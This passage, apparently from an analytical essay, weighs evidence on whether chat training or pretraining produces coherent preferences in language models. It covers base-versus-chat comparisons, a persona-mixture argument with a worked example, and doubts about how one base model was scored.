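Nearly all these results come from chat models, so their coherence may come from later training. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another and suspect that shared predictive training data is the cause, but developers also train their assistants towards similar behaviour. Later training can change which outcomes a model prefers. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama chat model on about 10,000 choices by a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found that this training made some models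 more inclined to put personal preferences above cultural norms and others less inclined.

Ajayi and colleagues tested one base model on the ladders, the base version of GLM-4.5. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, compared with 79.5% for the chat version without reasoning. MINT describes this as strong support for the view that a base model is a superposition of many personas and later training selects among them.

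A mixture of personas wouldn't by itself produce such a low score. Suppose a commuter persona has 60% of the weight, an angler persona has 40%, and both prefer more happiness to less. As the happiness on offer increases, the commuter's chance of choosing it over the alligator rises from 50% to 60%, and the angler's from 10% to 20%. The mixture's chance then rises from 34% to 44%. With fixed weights, an average of rising curves always rises. The curve can fall only if some personas prefer less happiness or if the wording of a step changes the weights, for instance because an ecstatic description sounds like a different sort of author. A conditional mixture allows the weights to change in this way, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

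The base model's figures are also hard to interpret. An appendix to the paper describes a strong trend in the wrong direction, as though the model consistently preferred the worse versions, but the results table reports a statistically reliable rise in 87.4% of the same curves. The researchers also scored the base model from its token probabilities instead of its repeated answers. Probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so if the researchers used them directly in the curves, the base model would have had few of the ties that help a chat model's curve to pass.

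A base model may also be bad at answering "A" or "B". *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found this problem when comparing base and chat models as judges of writing. At the sizes tested, the base models couldn't do the task at all, so the comparison couldn't separate what chat training taught the models about quality from what it taught them about acting as a judge.
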